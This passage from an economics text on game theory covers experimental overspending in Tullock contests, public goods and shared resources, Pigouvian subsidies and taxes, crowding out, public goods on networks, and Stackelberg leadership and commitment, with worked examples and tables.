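Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first laboratory test of the Tullock contest in 1989. They paired participants with changing partners to compete for \$8. In equilibrium each would spend \$2, but the participants spent \$2.24 on average. Later experiments found much more overspending. Of the 30 experiments in Sheremeta's 2013 review, 28 found significant overspending, ranging from 10% to 256%. The median across the studies was 72%.

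Nelson and Ryvkin's experiment in Florida, reported in *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), is a typical recent one. In the version where everyone moves at once, 81 students played 25 rounds in changing groups of three. In each round they received 240 points, could spend any part of them on a contest for another 240, and kept the rest. They spent 84.85 points on average instead of the predicted 53.33, so a group of three spent an average of about 255 points on a prize of 240. Practice helped only a little, since in the last five rounds the students still spent about 50% more than predicted.

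Overspending increases with group size. Sheremeta's 2013 review cites an experiment by Wooyoung Lim and colleagues with groups of two, four and nine players. The last column of the table combines the overspending rates from that experiment with the equilibrium formula.

| Players | Total spending in equilibrium | Overspending | Actual total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the prize | 30% | 65% of the prize |
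| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

Players also spend more when they have more to spend. Later work on the same 30 experiments found that this is true only up to a point, after which players with more money overspend less. Chowdhury and Marini (2024) revisit these experiments in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*.

People overspend in all-pay auctions too. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of a live auction for 100 points. Players raised their bids in steps of 5, and both paid their final bids. A player who had bid 95 when the rival had bid 100 would therefore lose 95 by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The rival then faced the same choice. The median pair's average winning bid was 50, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize.

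Players don't overspend in every kind of contest. In *rank-order tournaments*, where the prize goes to whoever produces the most but luck affects output, Sheremeta reports that average effort is close to the prediction. Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026), in *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, compared two three-player contests with the same equilibrium, an ordinary one and one in which losers cared who won. Players overspent in the ordinary contest. In the other, total spending wasn't statistically different from the prediction, although the player with the least at stake overspent in both. But Boosey and Brown found considerable overspending in their networks, even though spending changed with the externalities in the directions the theory predicts.

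### Why people overspend

People may spend more because they enjoy winning. If victory is worth an extra $w$ to each player, the equilibrium is the same as with a prize of $V + w$, so spending rises. Sheremeta tested this in 2010 by having groups of four compete 30 times for 120 points and then once for a prize of zero. More than 40% of participants spent points trying to win the prize of zero, and those who spent more on it had also tended to spend more in the earlier contests. But some may have spent points because the experimenter seemed to expect it, and people who were confused about the earlier contests may also have been confused about the last one.

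The size of this enjoyment is also hard to estimate. To explain the last rounds of their simultaneous contest, Nelson and Ryvkin have to assume that the joy of winning is worth about 120 points, half as much as the prize. With the same figure, they predict total spending of 270 to 284 points when players move one after another, but the students spent only 182 to 210. The players who moved last spent about as much as predicted, so Nelson and Ryvkin attribute the gap to the earlier movers, who spent far less than predicted. Joy of winning could still be part of the explanation, but a fixed amount of it can't account for all the behaviour.

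Mistakes can produce overspending because there is usually more room above the equilibrium than below it. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, groups of four again competed for 120 points, and the equilibrium was 22.5. Some participants could spend up to 60 and others only up to 40. Neither limit should matter to someone who chooses 22.5, but random choices would average 30 under the first limit and 20 under the second. The actual averages were close to these, at 29.3 and 21.0. Sheremeta cautions that participants with the higher limit also had more money, which may have made them more willing to spend.

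In these games, too, players lose little by making mistakes. In that contest, a player who alone spends 45 instead of 22.5 gives up only 4.5 points on average, and such a loss is hard to notice when each round ends in winning either 120 or nothing. When experimenters divide the prize in proportion to spending instead of drawing a winner, the equilibrium stays the same and overspending almost vanishes. This fits the theory that people have trouble learning from lotteries, but it fits joy of winning equally well, because a divided prize has no winner.

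Wrong beliefs about what others will do could explain some overspending in groups of more than two. Sheremeta thinks they do not, because a player who expects the rival to spend either more or less than the equilibrium amount should spend less than that amount. This is correct only for two players, whose equilibrium is at the peak of the best response. With four players and a prize of 120, someone who expects the others to spend 30 in total, instead of the equilibrium 67.5, should spend 30 instead of 22.5. Still, a player who cares only about average winnings should never spend more than a quarter of the prize, whatever they believe about the others. In the Florida experiment a quarter of the prize was 60 points, and average spending was well above that.

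A third motive is the wish to beat the rival as well as earn money, which makes a player count harm to the rival as a benefit. If two players care only about the difference between their payoffs, each spends $V/2$ and together they use up the whole prize, as evolutionary models also predict. Shakun Mago and colleagues fitted a model to their participants' choices and classified 67% as seeking a higher payoff relative to others and 51% as enjoying victory itself.

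The live auction offers some evidence on this motive. Ferraz and Houf told some players that they were or might be facing a human, and others that they might be facing a machine trained to play optimally. With the actual opponent held fixed, the first description raised the median price by 6.7 points and the second lowered it by 8.8. The descriptions seemed to affect how often people raised their own bids while already ahead, not how often they responded when behind. Such raises made up about half of what a typical player added to the price, so trying to recover a losing bid explains only part of the bidding. A simple dislike of losing to people doesn't explain the results either, because describing the opponent just as "an AI" had no detectable effect, and most participants guessed that they had faced an AI anyway.

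Several other explanations for high spending work only in some contests, or predict lower spending. People tend to overrate small chances, which would raise spending among 15 players but cut it by about half between two. Aversion to risk or losses should reduce spending, and experiments find that more cautious people do spend less. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show that players who overestimate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth. But when very overconfident players have few rivals, additional overconfidence makes them spend less, because they think a little effort is enough.

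Sheremeta (2016), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, tested many of these theories on the same people in an eight-part experiment. He found significant support for mistakes, systematic biases, joy of winning and concern for relative payoff, but impulsiveness mattered most. A single motive is therefore unlikely to cause the overspending, and these results may help explain why people keep overspending after many rounds of practice.

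Contestants can avoid wasteful spending when they have another way to settle the contest. Sheremeta's 2013 review describes experiments in which two contestants could talk first, and they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, the contestants could toss a coin for the prize, and they often did, even when one was stronger or when the loser could ignore the result and fight anyway.

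## Public goods and shared resources

A *public good* is something that many people can enjoy at once, such as street lighting or clean air. A *shared resource*, such as a lake or a pasture, is open to everyone, but what one person takes is no longer available to others. Giving to a public good therefore has a positive externality, and using a shared resource has a negative one. People who think only of themselves give too little to public goods and take too much from shared resources, and the resulting loss grows with the size of the group.

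### The same loss in both directions

Suppose $n$ flatmates play the game that two of them played earlier. Flatmate $i$ works on the flat for a fraction $g_i$ of a free day and relaxes for the rest. If $G$ is everyone's total work, flatmate $i$'s payoff is $(1 - g_i)G$, and a little more work changes it at the rate $1 - g_i - G$. In equilibrium this rate is zero for everyone, so they all work the same amount. Since $G$ is then $n$ times $g$,

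$$g = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

But if everyone works the same fraction $g$, each gets $ng(1-g)$, which is highest at $g = 1/2$.

Suppose $n$ people fish in a lake. Person $i$ puts in effort $x_i$, and the catch per unit of effort is $1 - X$, where $X$ is everyone's total effort. The payoff is $x_i(1 - X)$, the same as the profit of one of $n$ Cournot firms. The marginal gain from more effort is $1 - x_i - X$, so each person's equilibrium effort is again $1/(n+1)$. The total catch, $X(1-X)$, is largest when $X$ is $1/2$, an effort of $1/(2n)$ each.

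In equilibrium, a flatmate gets $n^2/(n+1)^2$ out of a possible $n/4$, and a fisher gets $1/(n+1)^2$ out of a possible $1/(4n)$. Both get the same fraction of what they could have had:

$$\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

| Players | Flatmate's payoff | Best possible | Fisher's payoff | Best possible | Fraction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0.028 | 0.05 | 56% |
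| 10 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 25 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 4% |

The fractions match because the fishers are playing a Cournot game, and so are the flatmates if we count their leisure instead of their work, as in the case of two flatmates. If $x_i = (1 - g_i)/n$, a flatmate's payoff is $n^2 x_i(1 - X)$, which is the fisher's payoff multiplied by $n^2$.

But newcomers have opposite effects in the two games. A new flatmate does a little work, so the others end up slightly better off, even as they fall further short of what they could achieve together. A new fisher leaves less for the others, and with enough fishers the lake is worth almost nothing to anyone.

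### How contributions turn into a public good

The flatmates' contributions are strategic substitutes, but this isn't true of all public goods. Cooper and John study people who each supply effort to a shared production process. Suppose the efforts $s_i$ and $s_j$ produce an amount $f(s_i, s_j)$ of the good, which is worth $u(f)$ to player $i$, and effort has a cost that depends only on $s_i$. The externality is $u' f_j$, where the subscript marks a derivative with respect to $s_j$. This is positive whenever more effort produces more of the good. The cross-derivative is

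$$u' f_{ij} + u'' f_i f_j.$$

The first term is positive if one player's effort makes the other's more productive. The second is negative if people value each extra unit of the good less than the one before. Cooper and John conclude that efforts are strategic complements only if the first effect outweighs the second.

If the good is linear, meaning that each unit given adds the same amount, both terms are zero and a player's best contribution does not depend on the other's. Contributions are substitutes when returns diminish, as in the example of neighbours who light a lane. They can be complements when returns increase, as in a campaign that achieves little until it is large.

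A *weakest-link* good is an extreme case of complements. Suppose each farmer along a river maintains one stretch of a dyke, and the water comes in wherever the dyke is lowest. No farmer gains by building higher than the lowest of the other stretches, but if the owner of that stretch raises it, the others have a reason to raise theirs. The minimum-effort experiment had this structure. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts, so contributions are substitutes again. For example, if one person clears the snow from a shared path, the others don't need to.

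Most laboratory experiments use the linear good. In a standard version, four players each have 20 units of money and can give any part of it to a common fund. Each unit in the fund pays 0.4 to every player, so player $i$ earns

$$20 - g_i + 0.4G.$$

Giving a unit costs a player 1 and returns 0.4 to that player, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy, and everyone earns 20. But each unit given returns 1.6 to the group as a whole, so if everyone gives everything, each earns 32. A player who keeps 20 while the other three give everything earns 44, and the givers earn 24 each. The dilemma depends on the group's size. With only two players, a unit given would return 0.8 in total, so giving would reduce the group's earnings.

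### Paying people to give and charging them to take

A government can make people take account of an externality by paying them for the benefit they bring to others, or charging them for the harm. Economists call these payments and charges Pigouvian subsidies and taxes, after Arthur Pigou.

Suppose the payoffs are in money. When all the flatmates work half the day, an extra unit of work by one of them gives each of the others 1/2, so the uncounted benefit is $(n-1)/2$. Adding this to a flatmate's marginal gain gives $1 - g_i - G + (n-1)/2$, which is zero for everyone exactly when they all work half the day. At the best level of fishing, a unit of effort costs each of the others $1/(2n)$, so the right tax is $(n-1)/(2n)$. The table compares the two remedies for ten players.

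| | Flatmates | Fishers |
|---|---|---|
| **Subsidy or tax per unit** | Subsidy of 4.5 | Tax of 0.45 |
| **Payoff without it** | 0.83 | 0.0083 |
| **Payoff with it, ignoring the government's budget** | 4.75 | 0.0025 |
| **Payoff after paying for the subsidy or sharing the revenue** | 2.5 | 0.025 |

The tax triples the value of the fishery but leaves the fishers worse off unless they get the revenue back, so they have good reason to oppose a tax without refunds. Flatmates would welcome the subsidy, at least until they had to pay for it.

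The last row assumes that each person's bill or refund is a fixed sum. If the government instead splits the actual cost or revenue equally, each player pays back a tenth of their own subsidy, or recovers a tenth of their own tax. The subsidy rate then has to rise to 5, and the tax rate to 0.5.

The government also has to estimate the externality at the outcome it wants rather than the current one. In the flatmates' original equilibrium, a unit of work gives others a benefit of about 8.2 that the worker doesn't take into account. A subsidy that high would lead everyone to work 83% of the day.

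In the linear game, each unit a player gives brings the other three players a total of 1.2, so the subsidy is 1.2 per unit. Any subsidy above 0.6 would be enough to make giving worthwhile, because the giver loses 0.6 on each unit.

### When people undo what the government does

A government could supply the public good itself, or move money to people who give more generously, instead of paying people to give. But if people already give voluntarily, they may adjust their giving in ways that cancel out the policy's effect.

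Suppose three neighbours each have an income of 40 and can give part of it towards a playground. Each one's payoff is the money they keep multiplied by the total given, $G$. A giver does best by keeping $G$. Their combined income of 120 is therefore split into $3G$ for private spending and $G$ for the playground, so $G$ is 30. Each gives 10, keeps 30 and gets a payoff of 900.

If the government takes 5 from the first neighbour and gives it to the second, the first gives 5 instead of 10, the second gives 15, and everyone still keeps 30, so total donations don't change. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that this happens even if people have different tastes and some are much more inclined to give than others. At given prices, the amount a giver chooses to spend privately depends only on the amount of the public good. Adding up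 everyone's budgets then gives an equation containing only total income and the amount of the good, so that amount can't depend on who has the money.

The same logic implies complete *crowding out*. If the government taxes each neighbour 5 and spends the 15 on the playground, each gives 5 less and the total is still 30.

Warr's result holds for a single public good when everyone affected by the transfer is already giving and nobody loses more than they were giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that larger transfers matter because they change who gives. If the government moves 20 from the first neighbour to the second, the first stops giving but can't take money out of the playground. The other two keep 33.3 each, and $G$ rises to 33.3. Similarly, a tax of 20 each would pay for a playground worth 60. Private giving would stop, and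 each neighbour's payoff would rise from 900 to 1,200, the highest they can all reach together. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, argue that this limit on neutrality matters in practice, because voluntary giving in a large economy falls so far short of the efficient amount that a government could easily tax people more than they give.

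People can undo some subsidies too, depending on where the money comes from. Suppose the government refunds half of every gift to the playground. If it covers the refunds by taxing the three neighbours equally, $G$ rises from 30 to 40. If it instead charges each neighbour a fixed tax of 5 and spends whatever is left after the refunds on the playground, $G$ stays at 30. Someone who gives one more unit gets half of it back, but the government then has half a unit less to spend, so the total rises by only half a unit. Each unit added to the total still costs the giver a full unit. Andreoni and Bergstrom show that the first kind of subsidy always increases the public good if people want more of both the public good and private goods as they get richer.

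Transfers that involve people who don't give can even make everyone better off. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a result of this kind by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. With the playground payoffs, suppose one rich neighbour has 100 and twenty others have 10 each. The rich neighbour gives 50 and the others give nothing, so each of the others gets a payoff of 500. If each of the twenty hands over 1 to the rich neighbour, the playground grows to 60 and their payoffs rise to 540 each. They couldn't easily arrange this, because each would prefer to let the other nineteen pay.

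Neutrality also fails if people enjoy the act of giving, an enjoyment James Andreoni called a *warm glow*. Someone who pays 5 in tax then cuts their gift by less than 5, because giving less reduces that enjoyment. A transfer increases the public good if the recipient cares more about the good itself, and less about the glow, than the person who loses the money. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also breaks down if givers consider how their gifts affect the relative prices of private goods. Barbieri and Malueg find that if people don't know each other's incomes, each unit of public spending can crowd out more or less than one unit of private giving.

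In one test of Warr's theorem, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, an unexpected transfer of income within groups left total giving unchanged, as predicted. Individuals adjusted their gifts by less than predicted, but the total held steady because the shortfall was similar for those who gained and those who lost. Outside the laboratory, public money for charities seems to crowd out private donations only partly, if at all.

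### When giving helps only the neighbours

Many public goods reach only some people. A farmer who tries a new seed teaches something to those who can see the field, so they have less reason to experiment themselves. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, model this by letting each player benefit only from their own contribution and those of the players linked to them.

Suppose a farmer who sees $k$ trials, including their own, gets $2\sqrt{k}$ minus the number they run. A farmer would run one trial if alone and none if they could see someone else's. In one kind of equilibrium, *specialists* each run a full trial and *free riders* run none. No two specialists are linked, and every free rider is linked to at least one specialist. Bramoullé and Kranton show that every network of two-way links has such an equilibrium, and that many networks have no other kind.

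They also find that adding a link can lower the total payoff. Suppose two farmers each have four neighbours who can see only that farmer's field. In the best equilibrium, the two farmers run one trial each and everyone else watches, for a total payoff of 18. If a new road lets the two farmers see each other's fields, they can no longer both be specialists. If one stops, that farmer's four neighbours have to run their own trials, so the number of trials rises from two to five. The total payoff falls to about 17.5, and no other equilibrium does better.

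The number of equilibria depends on the shape of the network. Suppose each unit from a neighbour replaces $\alpha$ units of a player's own contribution, and let $\lambda$ be the lowest eigenvalue, always negative, of the matrix that records who is linked to whom. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2011) shows that the equilibrium is unique if $\alpha$ is below $-1/\lambda$. If everyone is linked to everyone, $\lambda$ is $-1$, so the equilibrium is unique for any $\alpha$ below 1. In a star, where one central player is linked to four others, $\lambda$ is $-2$, so the threshold is 1/2. When $\alpha$ is above $-1/\lambda$, every stable equilibrium has some players who contribute nothing.

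*On the private provision of public goods on networks* (Allouch, 2015) shows that redistribution is not generally neutral on a network. If money moves between two givers with different neighbours, one giver's neighbours receive more and the other's receive less, and the neighbours' responses need not cancel out.

Bervoets and Makihara (2025), in *Public Goods in Networks*, show that helping a free rider to give can reduce total giving. In the star with $\alpha = 0.4$, if each player wants 1 unit, the four outer players give 1 each. This is worth 1.6 to the central player, who gives nothing. If the central player comes to want 2 units, that player gives 1.11, each outer player cuts back to 0.56, and total giving falls from 4 to 3.33. If $\alpha$ were 1/4, each unit from the central player would reduce the outer players' combined giving by exactly one unit. Bervoets and Makihara call players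 in such a position *neutral*, because nothing that happens to them affects total giving.

Links can also run one way. A farm that keeps a stream clean helps the next farm downstream but not the one upstream. If each farm benefits only from the farm just upstream, the first farm cleans, the second doesn't need to, the third does, and so on. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* that any network of one-way links without a loop has exactly one equilibrium with specialists and free riders. A one-way ring of three players has no such equilibrium, because specialists and free riders can't alternate around a ring with an odd number of players. Each player instead gives half of what they would give alone.

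Huang and colleagues also find that making a one-way link two-way never destroys an equilibrium with specialists. No two specialists are linked in either direction, so specialists still receive nothing from one another, while free riders may receive more. By contrast, the harmful road between the two farmers connected specialists who had no link before.

### Bargains and personal prices

In *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, Elliott and Golub (2019) ask what people could achieve by negotiating. In their example, three towns, X, Y and Z, can each pay to reduce pollution that wind or a river carries to the others. Each dollar X spends might be worth \$1 to Y and 60 cents to Z, each dollar Y spends 50 cents to Z, and each dollar Z spends \$1 to X.

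No town gains by acting alone, and no two towns can make a deal that helps both. For instance, X and Z can help each other, but a dollar from X brings Z only 60 cents. A deal among all three can help every town. If X spends \$100, Y \$96 and Z \$104, each gets back \$4 more than it spends.

Each town gets about \$1.04 for every dollar it puts in. That ratio is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of benefits, and it measures whether favours grow or shrink as they pass around the network. Elliott and Golub prove that everyone can gain by doing more if the eigenvalue is above 1, or by doing less if it is below 1. An outcome in which everyone does something is therefore Pareto-efficient exactly when the eigenvalue is 1.

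In a network, one town's effort may be worth far more to others than another town's, so a single subsidy rate won't work. A *Lindahl outcome* uses personal prices. Each town pays for the others' efforts at a price equal to their marginal value to it, and the others pay for its effort in the same way. The resulting outcome is efficient, and each town's effort equals the sum of the other towns' efforts, weighted by their marginal value to that town.

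Personal prices don't necessarily make everyone better off. In *When Do Markets Work?*, Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026) study people who trade fixed supplies of several goods, some of which affect other people. Those who enjoyed a lot of their neighbours' consumption for free may be worse off when they have to pay for it.

Li and colleagues also show that such a market can be efficient without any correction. Suppose two people trade food and flowers, and only one of them enjoys the other's flowers. That person buys too many flowers, and both would gain if they traded some of them for the other's food. But if each enjoys the other's flowers equally, the externality distorts both choices by the same factor, and because the supply of flowers is fixed, there is no better way to share them out. The flatmates' outcome was inefficient because the total amount of work in their game depended on what everyone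 chose.

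## Moving first and committing in advance

The two flatmates each worked a third of the day because they chose at the same time. Suppose instead that one of them lends out all of their own tools before the other wakes up, and so can't do any work. The other flatmate sees this and works half the day. The one without tools gets a payoff of 1/2 instead of 4/9, while the one who works gets 1/4.

The flatmate who commits is the *leader*, and the one who sees the commitment and responds is the *follower*. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 wrote about leadership between two firms.

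Let player 1 lead, and let $r_2(s_1)$ be the follower's best response. The leader's payoff is $\pi_1(s_1, r_2(s_1))$, and a little more of $s_1$ changes it at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial s_1} + \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial s_2}\, r_2'(s_1).$$

At the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the first term is zero, leaving only the follower's effect on the leader multiplied by the slope of the follower's best response. The leader gains by doing more than in the simultaneous game if this product is positive, and by doing less if it is negative. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi prove that the leader's best strategy also lies in this direction if the equilibria are unique and the leader's payoff, with the follower's response included, is concave.

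The table applies this to four games from earlier sections. In the last one, the makers of coffee machines and capsules compete in prices.

| Game | Effect × slope | Strategy if simultaneous | Leader's strategy | Follower's strategy | Payoff if simultaneous | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot firms | $-\frac{1}{3} \times -\frac{1}{2}$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
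| Price competition | $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{4}$ | 2/3 | 5/7 | 19/28 | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Flatmates | $\frac{2}{3} \times -\frac{1}{2}$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Coffee machines and capsules | $-\frac{1}{5} \times -\frac{1}{4}$ | 2/5 | 3/7 | 11/28 | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.154 |

The leader never does worse than in the simultaneous game, because the leader could choose the same strategy as there and the follower would respond as before. The follower, who best-responds, gains when the leader moves in the direction that helps them and loses when the leader moves in the other direction. The leader's direction is the sign of the follower's effect on the leader times the sign of the slope of the follower's best response. Multiplying this by the sign of the leader's effect on the follower gives the sign product, so the follower gains if the sign product is positive and loses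 if it is negative.

The last row is also price competition, but the products are complements, so the sign product is negative and the follower loses. The leader raises its price to make the other firm lower its own.

In the arms race with payoff $-e^{s_j - s_i} - s_i$, any equal level of arms was an equilibrium. A country that moves first knows that its enemy will match it, so it chooses zero arms, and each country gets $-1$. Moving first gets both countries out of a bad equilibrium, but only if the enemy can be sure the first country won't rearm.

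### Why the follower's payoff is never in between

Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that when two players are identical, the leader earns more than the follower if best responses slope down, and less if they slope up. In the article mentioned in the first section, von Stengel proves a similar result without assuming that best responses always slope the same way. His result applies to symmetric games with a unique symmetric equilibrium, in which a best-responding player's payoff always rises, or always falls, with the opponent's strategy. In these games, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than in the simultaneous game. For example, the follower in the price game above could not have earned 0.445.

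This has a short proof if best responses are unique and continuous. Let $r(x)$ be the best response to $x$, and let $B(x)$ be the payoff of a player who makes that response. Suppose $B$ rises with $x$. If it falls, relabeling both players' strategies makes it rise. Let $s^*$ be the equilibrium strategy, so each player gets $B(s^*)$ in the simultaneous game.

If the leader chooses some $x$ below $s^*$, the follower gets $B(x)$, which is less than $B(s^*)$. If the leader chooses some $x$ above $s^*$, then the follower's response $r(x)$ is less than $x$, because the best-response curve crosses the line of equal strategies only at $s^*$ and can't end up above the highest strategy available. The leader now faces an opponent who plays $r(x)$, and so can get at most $B(r(x))$. But

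$$B(r(x)) < B(x),$$

and $B(x)$ is what the follower gets. So the follower does better than the leader.

The remaining possibility is that the leader stays at $s^*$, and then all the payoffs are equal. This happens in a two-player Tullock contest between equals, where each player's best response has zero slope at the equilibrium. In *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, Possajennikov (2008) proves that, for a broader family of such contests, a player gains nothing by committing.

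Since leading is never worse than moving together, identical players either both want to lead or both want to follow. An earlier version of von Stengel's paper suggests that this makes it hard for them to settle on who leads.

### Who would go first?

In 1990, Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky added a stage before the game in which each player announces whether they will move early or late and must then keep to it. If both choose the same time, they play the simultaneous game. Otherwise, the early player leads.

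A Cournot firm whose rival moves late earns 1/8 by moving early and 1/9 by moving late. If the rival moves early, the firm earns 1/9 by moving early and 1/16 by moving late. Moving early is better either way, so both firms do it, and neither becomes the leader. When firms compete on price, a firm still prefers to move early if its rival moves late, but it prefers to move late if its rival moves early. This game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, one with each firm as leader, and each firm prefers the one in which the other leads.

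Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi work out the equilibria for ten combinations of externalities and slopes. Their results reduce to a rule about the sign product: a player prefers following to moving simultaneously exactly when the sign product, taken with that player as the responder, is positive.

| Sign product when player 1 responds | Sign product when player 2 responds | Order of moves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
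| − | − | Both early | Cournot firms, flatmates |
| + | + | Either player leads | Price competition |
| + | − | Player 2 leads | Player 1 sets a price, player 2 a quantity |

In the last row, both players benefit from the order of moves. With the demand from the section on firms, the price-setter earns 0.444 and the quantity-setter 0.479 if they move at the same time. If the quantity-setter moves first, it sells a little less and the price-setter raises its price. The price-setter then earns 0.463 and the quantity-setter 0.482.

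These predictions depend on monotone externalities. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, shows by counterexample that monotone best responses are not enough to predict the order of moves. Each player's payoff must also be monotone in the other's action.

In a second version of Hamilton and Slutsky's game, players don't announce their timing. Each either commits to a strategy in the first period, without knowing whether the other is doing the same, or waits to see what the other did. This makes leadership risky, because if two identical Cournot firms both commit to the leader's output of 1/2, the price falls to zero and both earn nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that fear of such a clash might deter people from committing.

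The two outcomes in which one firm leads and the other waits are still equilibria. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1996) ask which of the two is less risky when one firm has lower costs. Suppose one firm produces for free, the other has a unit cost of 0.1, and each can either wait or commit to the output it would choose as leader.

| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
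|---|---|---|
| **Profit if it alone commits** | 0.151 | 0.080 |
| **Profit if both wait** | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| **Profit if only the other commits** | 0.090 | 0.031 |
| **Profit if both commit** | 0.028 | −0.020 |

Given these profits, the low-cost firm should commit if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will wait, while the high-cost firm needs to be 85% sure. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in which players reason their way to the less risky equilibrium, to show that the low-cost firm also becomes the leader when firms can commit to any output.

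Laboratory players don't closely follow either version's predictions. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested the version with announcements in a quantity game. Everyone should choose to move early in this game, but a substantial proportion of participants chose the second period. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, tested the version without announcements and found that leader-follower equilibria were extremely rare and Cournot outcomes were common. This caution isn't very surprising, because players have little to gain from leading and much to lose from a clash.

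### Committing in an unequal contest

In an unequal contest, the favourite wants to commit to spending more and the underdog to spending less, because their best responses have opposite slopes at the equilibrium. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite who moves first spends more than in the simultaneous game, which leads the underdog to spend less. An underdog who moves first spends less than in the simultaneous game, and the favourite then spends less too.

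In the earlier contest, the prize is worth 2 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog. If the favourite spends $x_1$ first, the underdog responds with $\sqrt{x_1} - x_1$, and the favourite's payoff is $2\sqrt{x_1} - x_1$. This payoff is largest at $x_1 = 1$, where the underdog spends nothing. If the underdog spends $x_2$ first, the same steps give the underdog a payoff of $\sqrt{x_2/2} - x_2$, which is largest at $x_2 = 1/8$.

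| Order | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Favourite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| Favourite first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Underdog first | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

Both players do best when the underdog moves first. Wolfgang Leininger (1993) and *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Baik and Shogren 2008, first published in 1992), a comment on Dixit's article, let the contestants choose the order of moves. The underdog moves first in the only equilibrium. Total spending is also lower than when both move at the same time, as *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) reports for Leininger's model. In the example, it falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

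Dixit's favourite would overspend if forced to move first, but wouldn't choose to move first. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested the forced version in the laboratory. Favourites who moved first spent more than in the simultaneous equilibrium, underdogs often chose their best response, and the players' combined spending used up significantly more of the prize.

The result can change if fighting damages the prize, as when a war ruins the territory that both sides want. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi find that the favourite may then move first, or both players may choose to move at the same time. Even equal contestants may want to commit, because a rival's effort now shrinks the prize as well as reducing a player's chance of winning it.

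Dixit finds that with many players, any one of them will overspend as leader if no rival has more than a 50% chance of winning. With three equal players and a prize of 100, each spends 22.2 and earns 11.1 if they move together. If one moves first, it spends 37.5 and earns 12.5, while the other two each cut back to 18.75 and earn 6.25.

### Investing before the competition starts

Firms can rarely commit to a price or an output directly. But they can build a factory, advertise or do research, and these decisions affect how they compete later. In *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) classify such investments by whether they make the firm a tougher or softer competitor, and by whether firms' best responses slope up or down.

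Suppose firm 1 makes an investment that a rival can see. The investment changes firm 1's later strategy, and the rival responds. The investment makes firm 1 *tough* if the change in its strategy hurts the rival, and *soft* if the change helps the rival. As before, the sign product determines whether the rival's response hurts or helps firm 1. The table shows whether firm 1 should invest more or less than it would if the rival couldn't see the investment.

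| | Sign product negative (quantity competition) | Sign product positive (price competition) |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes the firm tough** | More ("top dog") | Less ("puppy dog") |
| **Investment makes the firm soft** | Less ("lean and hungry look") | More ("fat cat") |

A machine that cuts production costs makes a firm tough. If its rival's strategy stayed fixed, a small cut in unit cost would be worth that cut times the firm's output. In the Cournot game, the rival responds by producing less, which raises the value by a third. In the price game with substitute products, the rival responds by cutting its price, which lowers the value by a fifteenth. The rival's response therefore gives the Cournot firm an extra reason to buy the machine and the price-setter a reason not to.

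Advertising can make a firm soft. In one of Fudenberg and Tirole's examples, an established firm advertises early and wins some customers before a competitor arrives. Cutting its price would then be expensive, because those customers would get the lower price too. A firm with many such customers, which Fudenberg and Tirole call a fat cat, keeps its price high, so its competitor can charge more as well. Rasmusen (2001) points out that the example works only if the newcomer's advertising can't reach those early customers, a condition the article doesn't state.

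All this assumes the rival will stay in the market. If a firm wants to keep the rival out, only the effect on the rival's profit matters, not the slope of the reaction curves. The firm should then invest more in whatever makes it tough and less in whatever makes it soft. An established firm might therefore advertise heavily if it expects to share the market with a competitor, but sparingly if it hopes to keep one out.

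### Paying managers not to maximize profit

A firm's owners can also commit by choosing what to reward their manager for. John Vickers made this argument in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked it out for managers whose pay depends on a mixture of profit and sales revenue:

$$\alpha \times \text{profit} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{sales}.$$

Since profit is sales minus costs, this equals sales minus $\alpha$ times costs. A manager with $\alpha$ below 1 behaves as if production were cheaper than it is, and so produces more.

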